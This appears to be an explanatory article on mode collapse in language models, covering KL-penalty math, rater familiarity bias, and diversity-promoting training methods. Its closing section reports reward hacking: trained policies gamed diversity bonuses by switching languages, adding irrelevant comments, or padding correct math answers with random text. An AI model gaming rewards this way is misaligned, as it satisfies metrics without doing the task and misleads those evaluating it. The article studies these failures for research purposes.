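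Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may converge because developers use similar data or train on text that other models wrote, but they don't establish the cause. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, for example, came partly from DeepSeek and OpenAI models. If many developers train on text from the same few models, their own models could converge even if the developers use different rewards.

Reward models could add to the loss of variety by favoring one of several equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each response and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating when responses were of similar quality. But even a good reward model would show some of that drop, because random errors in the ratings affect the correlation more when the real differences are small.

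*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared people's ideas with those of GPT-3 or GPT-4, both now old models, on the same tasks in five datasets. The models' ideas were more alike in every dataset. In a broader comparison, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that a typical chatbot did at least as well as the average person, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

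### Do people who write with AI become more alike?

People can reject or rewrite a model's output, so their work need not become as uniform as the model's. The best current estimate is that it becomes slightly more uniform. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies comparing people working with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more like its peers than about 63% of unassisted pieces are like theirs, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

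An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated the effect at 0.863 from only six experiments. The lower end of its margin of error is about 0.40, close to the newer estimate. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effects when people generated ideas for a specific problem, and weaker ones in more open-ended exercises.

Incentives may also change the size of the effect. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and one in which 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Half could use GPT-5 Mini. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality compared with other participants, and the other half could earn one for technical quality.

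Most of the writers who had AI asked it for a complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up". The writers' edits restored much of the variety, but in most tests their final texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote without AI.

Among the pitch writers with AI, the originality bonus led to more varied texts on six of seven embedding measures. The story writers showed a similar but statistically insignificant tendency. Writers who were paid for originality copied less of the AI's text, and the technical quality of their writing was somewhat lower.

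The pitch trial is better evidence than anything from gymnastics that an originality bonus can work, because FIG never ran this kind of experiment on its own bonus. But the trial's bonuses also differed in how competitive they were, since only the most original participants could win the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the one for quality. Competition itself may have encouraged people to put more of their own work into the text.

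AI doesn't always make writing more alike. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no homogenization of essays in an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade 211 Middlebury College students to use AI while they learned about a technical topic and wrote an essay. One likely reason is that only 29% of the students with access asked AI to draft text, according to the chat logs, while 56% asked it to explain concepts.

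Outside experiments, it is harder to separate the effect of AI from other changes in how people write. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writing complexity varied less within all three collections. But the abstracts had been growing more alike for years before that, and for the news articles the researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI-written text and the later decline in variation. They did find a link for Reddit, but it is weak evidence of cause and effect because the test used lags of up to 20 months and the data end only two years after ChatGPT's release.

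Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment is more convincing. They had three language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. The variation in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, while the meaning of most texts barely changed. The opposite happened to Olmo 3's stories, where wording became more varied as meaning narrowed. The difference makes sense, because a model that edits a text starts with the author's ideas and mostly changes the style. The editing also removes some information about the author. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the published study, reports that after the rewriting, software was on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics.

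## Why does a fixed reward push a model toward one kind of answer?

Reward training usually gives each response a fixed score and adjusts the policy to raise the average score, which is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring response. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model, but at the strengths developers often use, a slightly higher score can still make one answer nearly certain. The scores may also be biased toward familiar text, which human raters seem to prefer.

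### The best policy without a penalty

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a prompt at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. A policy that gives all three equally often averages 0.8, and one that alternates between the best two averages 0.95. Only a policy that always gives the first answer averages 1.0. If two answers tie for the top score, the policy can mix them in any proportion or drop one without lowering its average.

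Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that a better reward model wouldn't prevent it. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible response, the best policy would still give only the highest-scoring response. Someone who asks for a joke every morning doesn't want the same one each time, even if it's the best, but an average of fixed scores doesn't account for this.

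### What the KL penalty changes

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the policy's probability of giving response y, q(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize

J = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

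To find the best policy, combine the two sums:

J = −β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (q(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The values of q(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

In terms of p\*, the objective is

J = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p\*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, in which a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

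Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the reference model gives each half the time. With β at 0.1, a policy that always gives the better answer gets 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.069, or 0.931. A policy that keeps the even split has no penalty and gets 0.950. Because of the penalty, the best policy is a mixture that gives the better answer 73% of the time and gets 0.962.

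### How a small lead becomes a near-certainty

Dividing p\* for one response by p\* for another cancels Z and leaves the odds between them:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use these odds to work out when the best policy is a varied one. Two simple cases show the difficulty:

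| β | Rewards 1.0 and 0.9, equal reference probabilities | Equal rewards, reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.01 | About 22,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 | More than 10^43 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

In the first case, the reward gap stays at 0.1 while the odds grow exponentially as β falls. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for β.

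The same formula gives Slocum and colleagues' figure of 99.9999%. An 80–20 split among raters implies a reward gap of ln 4, so with β at 0.1 the odds are 4^10, or roughly a million to one.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a β of 0.01 may be weak in one training run and moderate in another.

These odds also compare two individual responses, and one kind of answer can include many. Suppose one response scores 1.0 and a thousand others score 0.9, all equally likely under the reference model. At a β of 0.1, the policy would still give one of the thousand more than 99% of the time, but at 0.01 it would do so only about 4% of the time.

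In the second case, β makes no difference. This matters for tasks with checkable answers, where every correct solution typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. If the reference model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the best policy does too, however weak the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1.0 if the model formatted it correctly, and anything else earned nothing. They tried KL penalties of several strengths, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start.

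The formula explains only part of that result. It predicts that the odds between 1 and 2 stay the same, so it doesn't explain why one of the numbers disappears or why any run would settle on 2. The training process must have widened the gap, perhaps through the feedback loop that *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which answer the best policy gives more often. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model gave an answer with a reward of 0.75 about 6.7 times as often as an answer with a reward of 1.0. The best policy gives them equally often only if β is about 0.132. At 0.15, the more familiar answer is slightly more common. At 0.1, the better answer is about 1.8 times as common as the other, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as common.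 A developer could tune β to balance this pair, but another pair would probably need a different value.

### Would another kind of KL penalty help?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse can be the correct solution to the problem developers have set. In that case, more computing power or a better training algorithm would only bring the policy closer to collapse.

One option is to change the penalty. The version above, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL, Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)], averages over the reference model's responses instead. It grows very large if the policy almost never gives a response that the reference model often gives, so it might protect variety.

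That expectation comes from fitting simple curves. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two separate humps, reverse KL tends to put the curve on one hump, while forward KL spreads it across both. A language model is flexible enough to match both humps under either measure, so the result depends on which distribution is optimal under the whole objective.

With a forward KL penalty, and as long as a top-scoring response is among those the reference model can give, the best policy is

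p\*(y) = β q(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is whatever number above the highest reward makes the probabilities add up to 1. For rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal reference probabilities, the odds are 2.4 to 1 at a β of 0.1, 20 to 1 at 0.01 and 200 to 1 at 0.001. That is far gentler than reverse KL, but it is still a heavy preference for an answer that is only slightly better. When the rewards are equal, odds of 9 to 1 under the reference model again stay at 9 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards instead of relying on either penalty.

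Their analysis describes the policy that training would reach if it succeeded completely, but real training may stop long before that. Some runs also have no KL penalty, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's Think line. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the formula for p\* doesn't apply to these runs.

### Is it enough that every answer stays possible?

Korbak and colleagues drew a much more favourable conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the KL penalty prevents distribution collapse and helps the model keep its original variety.

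Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make a related argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert errors into correct mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. Both models have a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability widely. Every possible action therefore keeps a probability above zero, and Juneja and colleagues argue that this rules out mode collapse.

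Because exp(R/β) is always positive, any response the reference model could give remains possible, including gibberish. Statisticians call this full support. But at odds of 22,000 to 1, the chance that 16 samples include the less likely answer is about 0.07%, and a user would need about 15,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it. At 2.7 to 1, 16 samples would almost certainly include both answers. Both policies have full support, but users would notice variety only in the second.

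So Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalty prevents the most extreme collapse, in which the policy can give only one response. GX-Chen and colleagues also want all high-scoring responses to have a high probability, which the penalty doesn't guarantee.

The entropy bonus keeps answers possible and also makes their probabilities more even. If it has the same weight as the KL penalty, the best policy uses the square root of each reference probability, so a 9 to 1 ratio between two answers with equal rewards becomes 3 to 1. But the bonus makes rare responses more likely whether or not they are good, so bad ones must score low enough to stay rare.

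Juneja and colleagues' models may also stay varied because the first model's reward isn't fixed. When it keeps inserting the same error, the second model can learn to catch that error, which then stops earning a reward.

### What if raters prefer familiar text?

The argument so far holds even if the scores are correct, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they are biased, because raters favour typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality.

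Zhang and colleagues express the bias as an extra term in the reward:

R(y) = U(y) + α ln q(y)

Here U(y) is how useful the response really is, and q(y) is its probability under a base model, used as a proxy for familiarity. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. A difference in typicality of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM.

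This is good evidence that raters favour typical responses, but not that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organization, and the more typical one may be more helpful.

A second test provides weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked whether five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response. The models did so in 52–62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But the pairs weren't matched for correctness, so the models may have assigned higher probabilities to the preferred responses because they were better answers. In one dataset, the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

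If the bias is real, its effect on the policy follows from the formula for p\*. Suppose the reference model also supplies the familiarity term. Since exp(α ln q(y)/β) equals q(y)^(α/β), the best policy becomes

p\*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(U(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the exponent on q(y) above 1, which makes common responses more dominant. In the earlier example of two equally useful answers with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β if there is no bias. If α equals β, the odds become 9², or 81 to 1, and if α is three times β, they become 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. With the bias, weakening the KL penalty therefore makes the rarer answer disappear.

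The measured α of about 0.6 can't go directly into this formula, though, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the appropriate α is a hundred times smaller. With β at 0.1, a measured α of 0.57 then gives an exponent of about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The data support the direction of the effect but don't show that it is large enough to explain the collapse seen in deployed models.

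*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that even a perfectly estimated reward model would have this bias, because the bias is part of the preferences themselves. The paper found no such built-in direction in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models could be less or more varied than the data they were meant to match, depending on the model and dataset. That makes sense because perfect imitation would reproduce all the variety in the examples, whereas perfect reward maximization may exclude most of them.

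### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same pun about coffee getting "mugged" every time. With verbalized sampling, the user asks once for five jokes and the probability of each. Even if a collapsed model still gives its most typical response to this request, that response contains five different jokes.

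The main experiments compared 30 responses to each prompt. The table gives the average semantic diversity across models on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of the ordinary request. But simply asking for five answers at once accounted for about 60% of the gain for stories and nearly 90% for jokes. Quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by 0.9 to 2.8 points out of 100.

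Human raters saw a similar pattern when they used a four-point scale to judge how much the outputs in each pair differed. For jokes, the average rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and to 3.01 with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the average rose from 1.90 to 2.07 with a plain list and to 2.39 with probabilities.

Changing the prompt can also recover variety that training seems to have removed. With ordinary requests, the diversity score of the model Tulu fell from 22.5 before fine-tuning to 5.3 after preference training. With verbalized sampling, the preference-trained model scored about 15, roughly two thirds of its score before fine-tuning.

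The method takes longer and uses more tokens than asking for a single answer, and weaker models sometimes produce worse text when given the more complicated request. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

Later tests gave mixed results on how useful the stated probabilities are. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling about as good as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. The smaller Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% versus 92.4%.

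Asking a model for probabilities seems more useful when the goal is to predict how people's answers vary. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on cognitive experiments, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the distribution of human responses. On text experiments, its estimates had a median divergence of 0.11 from the real distribution, compared with 0.29 for ten repeated samples of the model's own answer.

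*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) explains that verbalized sampling brings out more candidates without changing the model's underlying distribution, so neither result means that the prompt has fixed the policy. Someone who asks for one coffee joke will probably still get the pun.

### Would a penalty for repetition help?

A developer might try to borrow the rule against repeated elements from gymnastics by deducting reward for phrases or ideas that recur within a response. The new reward would be R(y) minus a deduction that depends on y. Each response would still have one fixed reward, so the derivation of p\* still holds with the new reward in place of the old one.

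Suppose one story scores 1.0 but repeats two phrases, while another scores 0.9 and repeats nothing. The reference model produces them equally often, and β is 0.01. Without a deduction, the best policy produces the first story about 22,000 times as often as the second. Deducting 0.1 for each repeated phrase lowers the first story's reward to 0.8, and the best policy then produces the second story about 22,000 times as often as the first. The deduction replaces one dominant story with another, much as the NCAA's cut replaced the Yurchenko full with the 1.5.

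The new highest-scoring answer contains no repetition, so the policy can give it 16 times in a row without losing any reward. To discourage that, the reward would have to depend on the policy's other answers.

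## Can a reward pay for rare but good answers?

Several recent training methods reward answers that are both rare and good. In tests, these methods kept a model's answers varied, often without lowering their quality. They are most reliable when software can check whether an answer is correct and whether two answers are the same. For stories or advice, another model has to make both judgments, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes.

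Most of these methods modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Because GRPO samples the responses together, each one's reward can depend on how many of them give the same answer.

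### How a common answer becomes more common

A policy samples its common answers more often than its rare ones, so the common ones receive more of the updates. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, analyses the resulting feedback loop. In a simplified model where the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers, the odds between any two of them change according to

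d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Here t is training time, p is an answer's probability, and a is its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). Sinha and colleagues conclude that a small lead grows exponentially until one answer takes over, even when several are equally good.

The equation doesn't support the last part. Suppose two good answers earn 1 and a bad one earns 0. If the bad answer's probability is p₃, the average reward is 1 − p₃. Each good answer then has an advantage of p₃, and the equation becomes

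d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)p₃

The more common good answer does pull ahead, but more and more slowly as the bad answer disappears. If the three answers start at 30%, 20% and 50%, solving the equations gives these odds:

| Probability of the bad answer | Odds between the good answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 12.8 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 38 to 1 |

Each tenfold drop in the bad answer's probability takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. In the long run, the odds grow about as fast as the square root of training time, far slower than exponentially. A real training run could easily stop with both good answers still in use.

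But GRPO strengthens the loop because it usually divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. When the bad answer's probability has fallen to 1%, this makes the pull about ten times as strong. Random sampling can also shift the odds in either direction. Both effects might help explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model nearly always settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

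The loop can even favor a worse answer for a while. Suppose answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 have probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, so the average reward is 0.64. Probability times advantage is 0.036 for the best answer and 0.156 for the second best, so the second best's lead grows at first. The best answer should eventually overtake it, but only if the policy still samples the best answer often enough to learn from it.

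### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which adds one step to GRPO. After sampling a group of responses, the training program divides each response's reward by the share of the group that gives the same answer, then runs the usual update.

Suppose five of eight responses give answer A, one gives answer B, and two are wrong. A and B are both correct and would normally receive a reward of 1. If we divide that reward by the share of responses that give the same answer, each A receives 1 ÷ (5/8) = 1.6 and the single B receives 1 ÷ (1/8) = 8. The wrong responses still receive 0. The average is 2, so training makes B more likely and A slightly less likely, even though A is correct.

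Because this reward depends on rarity, an answer regains its value if the policy gives it less often, unlike the Yurchenko full after the NCAA cut its value. In the simplified model, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward, so rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 lead to probabilities of 53% and 47%. At those probabilities, both answers receive a reward of about 1.9 after scaling, so the policy gains nothing by shifting toward either.

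Proportional shares are less attractive when there are many mediocre answers. If the policy could also give 100 different answers worth 0.1 each, together they would take 84% of the total. The shares also depend on where the reward scale starts, which is arbitrary for a preference-trained reward model because its scores only have meaning relative to one another. Adding 10 to every score would change shares of 53% and 47% to 50.2% and 49.8%. The method is therefore better suited to checkable tasks, where wrong answers earn exactly zero.

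The main language model experiment used tasks of this kind. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small model, on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers each. One type of puzzle asks for a causal diagram that fits some observations, another for an arrangement of blocks that matches a view from above, and the third for a logical expression that fits partial data. The number of valid answers is finite, so the researchers could calculate what share of them each trained model found:

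| Training method | Causal diagrams | Block arrangements | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL is an earlier method that also aims to match probabilities to rewards. The gains over both methods are large, but the comparison omits the model before training, so it doesn't show how much of the model's original variety the new method preserved.

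The group also has to be large enough to estimate how common an answer is. On the causal diagrams, groups of four recovered only 17.6% of the valid answers, barely more than ordinary GRPO. Groups of 16 did better, but the results didn't improve steadily with size. Rare answers in a large group can receive huge rewards, so the researchers set a minimum frequency to use in the division. The 43.9% in the table was the best result from the 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency they tried.

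The method also helped a model that designs drug-like molecules. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, it found 7,371 different molecules that scored at least 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. On a harder version of the task, which restricted the chemical reactions that could be used to make each molecule, it found 1,478 within 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found about one.

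Software can easily tell whether two answers to the puzzles are the same. It compares the structures of diagrams and block arrangements, and converts logical expressions to a standard form so that "x AND y" matches "y AND x". Stories have no standard form. If 16 stories all differ by at least a word and the program counts only exact matches, each has a frequency of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number and favors none of them.

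A coarser definition can also miss some kinds of variety. In a navigation task with two equally good destinations, 35 routes led to one and seven to the other. The researchers measured variety by destination, and the scaled reward kept both destinations in use, but the policy still settled on a few routes to each.

### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

GX-Chen and colleagues base Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) on the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy's odds of choosing one answer over another depend on both the answers' rewards and their probabilities under the reference model, so two good answers become equally likely if the one with the lower reference probability has a slightly higher reward.

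A developer first decides what reward counts as good. For each prompt, the training program picks an anchor z, a good answer that the reference model gives relatively often. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β ln[q(z)/q(y)]

where q is the reference model's probability and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

If two answers both earn 1.0 but the reference model gives one nine times as often as the other, MARA with β at 0.1 raises the rarer answer's reward by 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, which is enough to make the two equally likely. With β at 0.001, an increase of 0.0022 has the same effect.

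MARA also removes quality differences above the threshold. If the reference model is equally likely to give an answer scored 1.0 and one scored 0.9, and both count as good, MARA raises the second score to 1.0. The policy then gives each answer half the time and averages 0.95 on the original scale.

MARA uses a fixed reference model to measure how familiar an answer is, so an answer's reward doesn't fall when the policy starts repeating it. It sets the rewards so that the best policy is a varied one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more variety with no loss of quality, and the method worked with both forward and reverse KL penalties.

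The formula treats every distinct response separately, so no one has to decide whether two answers are the same. But for open-ended text, this separate treatment can leave a common idea dominant. If 900 good responses compare time to a river and 100 compare it to a thief, making all 1,000 equally likely would still produce the river comparison 90% of the time.

The threshold also has to be trustworthy. At a β of 0.1, a response one millionth as likely as the anchor would receive an extra 1.38. This bonus is useful if the response is an overlooked solution, but harmful if it is nonsense that the reward model has scored too highly. Checkable tasks have this problem too, since *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that an automatic checker can give equal rewards to two responses that are not equally correct.

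### Rewarding differences in meaning

For open-ended text, a training program needs some way to recognise that two differently worded jokes are the same joke. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a classifier for this. Their method, DARLING, works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each.
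2. A classifier sorts the responses into groups with the same meaning.
3. Each response gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.
4. The training program multiplies quality by diversity and uses the result as the reward in GRPO.

In one example, two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two are unrelated to them or to each other. Each bug joke differs from only two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two thirds of its quality score. The unrelated jokes keep their full scores.

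Multiplication excludes weak answers more effectively than inverse probability scaling does. In a large group with a perfect classifier and no KL penalty, two answers with quality scores of 1.0 and 0.9 again settle at 53% and 47%, where each receives a reward of about 0.47. A third answer with a quality score of 0.1 can't receive more than 0.1, however rare it is, so it disappears, whereas inverse probability scaling would keep it at 5%.

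Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, the table gives its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and the number of different answers it gave per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety:

| Training method | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
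| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely text | 45.6% | 3.53 |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING more than restored the variety that ordinary GRPO removed. It adds a diversity reward and drops GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. Dropping the division alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in win rate, but the gain in variety seems to require both changes, because the diversity reward with the division left in produced only 3.35 different answers.

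NoveltyBench was a favorable test for DARLING because the classifier used for DARLING's training reward was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own. Still, the sample responses clearly differ. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the larger Llama model answered "Amazon" four times before training. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. It also explained each choice at length, although the user had asked it not to.

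Li and colleagues needed a separate classifier for mathematics, because two solutions can reach the same answer by different methods. They had a large language model label pairs of solutions as equivalent or different, then trained a smaller one on those labels, so what counts as a new method depends on the larger model's labels.

### Training separate roles

Someone who asks for Einstein's birthday needs one correct answer, while someone looking for story ideas may want six. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA, which trains one model for both situations. The model should answer normally unless the prompt assigns it a role, such as "You are role 3", in which case its answer should differ from those of the other roles.

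During training, the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles. The roles have no personality descriptions, so the model must find its own ways to vary the answers. Each response gets a quality reward and a separate bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. If two roles give identical answers, both get a diversity score of zero, however different the remaining four are. In DARLING, each of those two responses would keep four fifths of its quality score.

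MODA gives a response the diversity bonus only if its quality score passes a threshold, which is based on the original model's scores for the same prompt. The threshold is the lowest of those scores plus a set fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. If five of the original model's responses score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2. Most of the original responses would pass, but the threshold still stops the model from earning a bonus for nonsense.

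When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original Qwen3-8B model named about 18 different shades, and the MODA version named 40. On a set of open-ended prompts, the average distance between responses was 0.132 for the original model and 0.482 for the MODA version. The DARLING version reached only 0.203, and the DivPO version, which was trained on preference pairs chosen for variety as well as quality, reached only 0.274. The researchers used the role instructions when testing every method, which probably favored the method trained with them.

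Another example shows how a new habit can replace an old one. Asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. Under the six roles, the MODA model gave six different titles, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The distance measure evidently didn't discourage titles containing "night."

It is also unclear how much the roles contribute. In one comparison, a version of the method trained with only one role had an average distance of 0.239, against 0.257 with six roles. The original model, when simply told its role, reached 0.145. Most of the gain in that comparison therefore came from the reward. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Compute Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2026) had also used separate modes before MODA, to improve the results of repeated sampling.

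### Matching a distribution instead

The main alternative is to leave the reward alone and add a second training objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). DMPO samples a group of responses and uses each response's reward to set its target share of the group's total probability. It then penalizes the policy when the policy's relative probabilities for those responses differ from the targets.

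Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(reward/α), so a larger α makes the shares more even. For two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the target shares are 52% and 48% if α is 1, but 73% and 27% if α is 0.1.

DMPO assigns a share to every response in the group, so it doesn't need to check whether two responses give the same answer. It can't help a good answer that the policy never samples. To avoid favoring short responses, it compares average probability per token instead of total probability, so two responses of very different lengths can match their targets even though one is still far more likely than the other.

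*Beyond Mode Collapse* tests DMPO on optimization problems that have many valid solutions but few good ones, such as finding a short route through many cities. DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems presented as images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Performance on mathematics improved by 2.0%. The policy found better solutions, which suggests that it kept exploring, but this is only indirect evidence that its final answers are more varied.

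### How models game diversity bonuses

If a bonus measures wording, a policy can earn it by changing only the wording. Li and colleagues tried replacing DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in only one response. On chat prompts, the count matched DARLING's quality but produced 3.59 different answers per prompt instead of 5.49. On mathematics, the policy often switched languages or added comments about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on the first attempt fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% that GRPO achieved without a diversity bonus.

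A diversity bonus based on meaning is harder to cheat, but a model can still exploit it if the reward for quality covers only part of the response. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve a school-level math problem correctly, then fill the rest of its response with random text. The model got the main reward for the correct answer and the diversity bonus for the random text.

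When the researchers reduced the bonus for responses that had little to do with the prompt, the model added random text that sounded related to the problem. They didn't see this when a reward model scored the whole response, presumably because the irrelevant text lowered the score.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the bonus and gives it only to correct solutions. This stops the policy from trading correctness for variety. It wouldn't necessarily stop the trick with random text, because those responses were correct, but the cap would limit how much the policy could gain from it.

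The strongest evidence for a quality threshold comes from the MODA experiments. The researchers removed the threshold and simply added the quality and diversity rewards together, with different weights on diversity:

| Reward | Average distance | Accuracy on general tests, with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 0.976 | 5.7% |
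| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 0.970 | 5.4% |
| Diversity only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
| MODA, with threshold | 0.257 | 71.6% |

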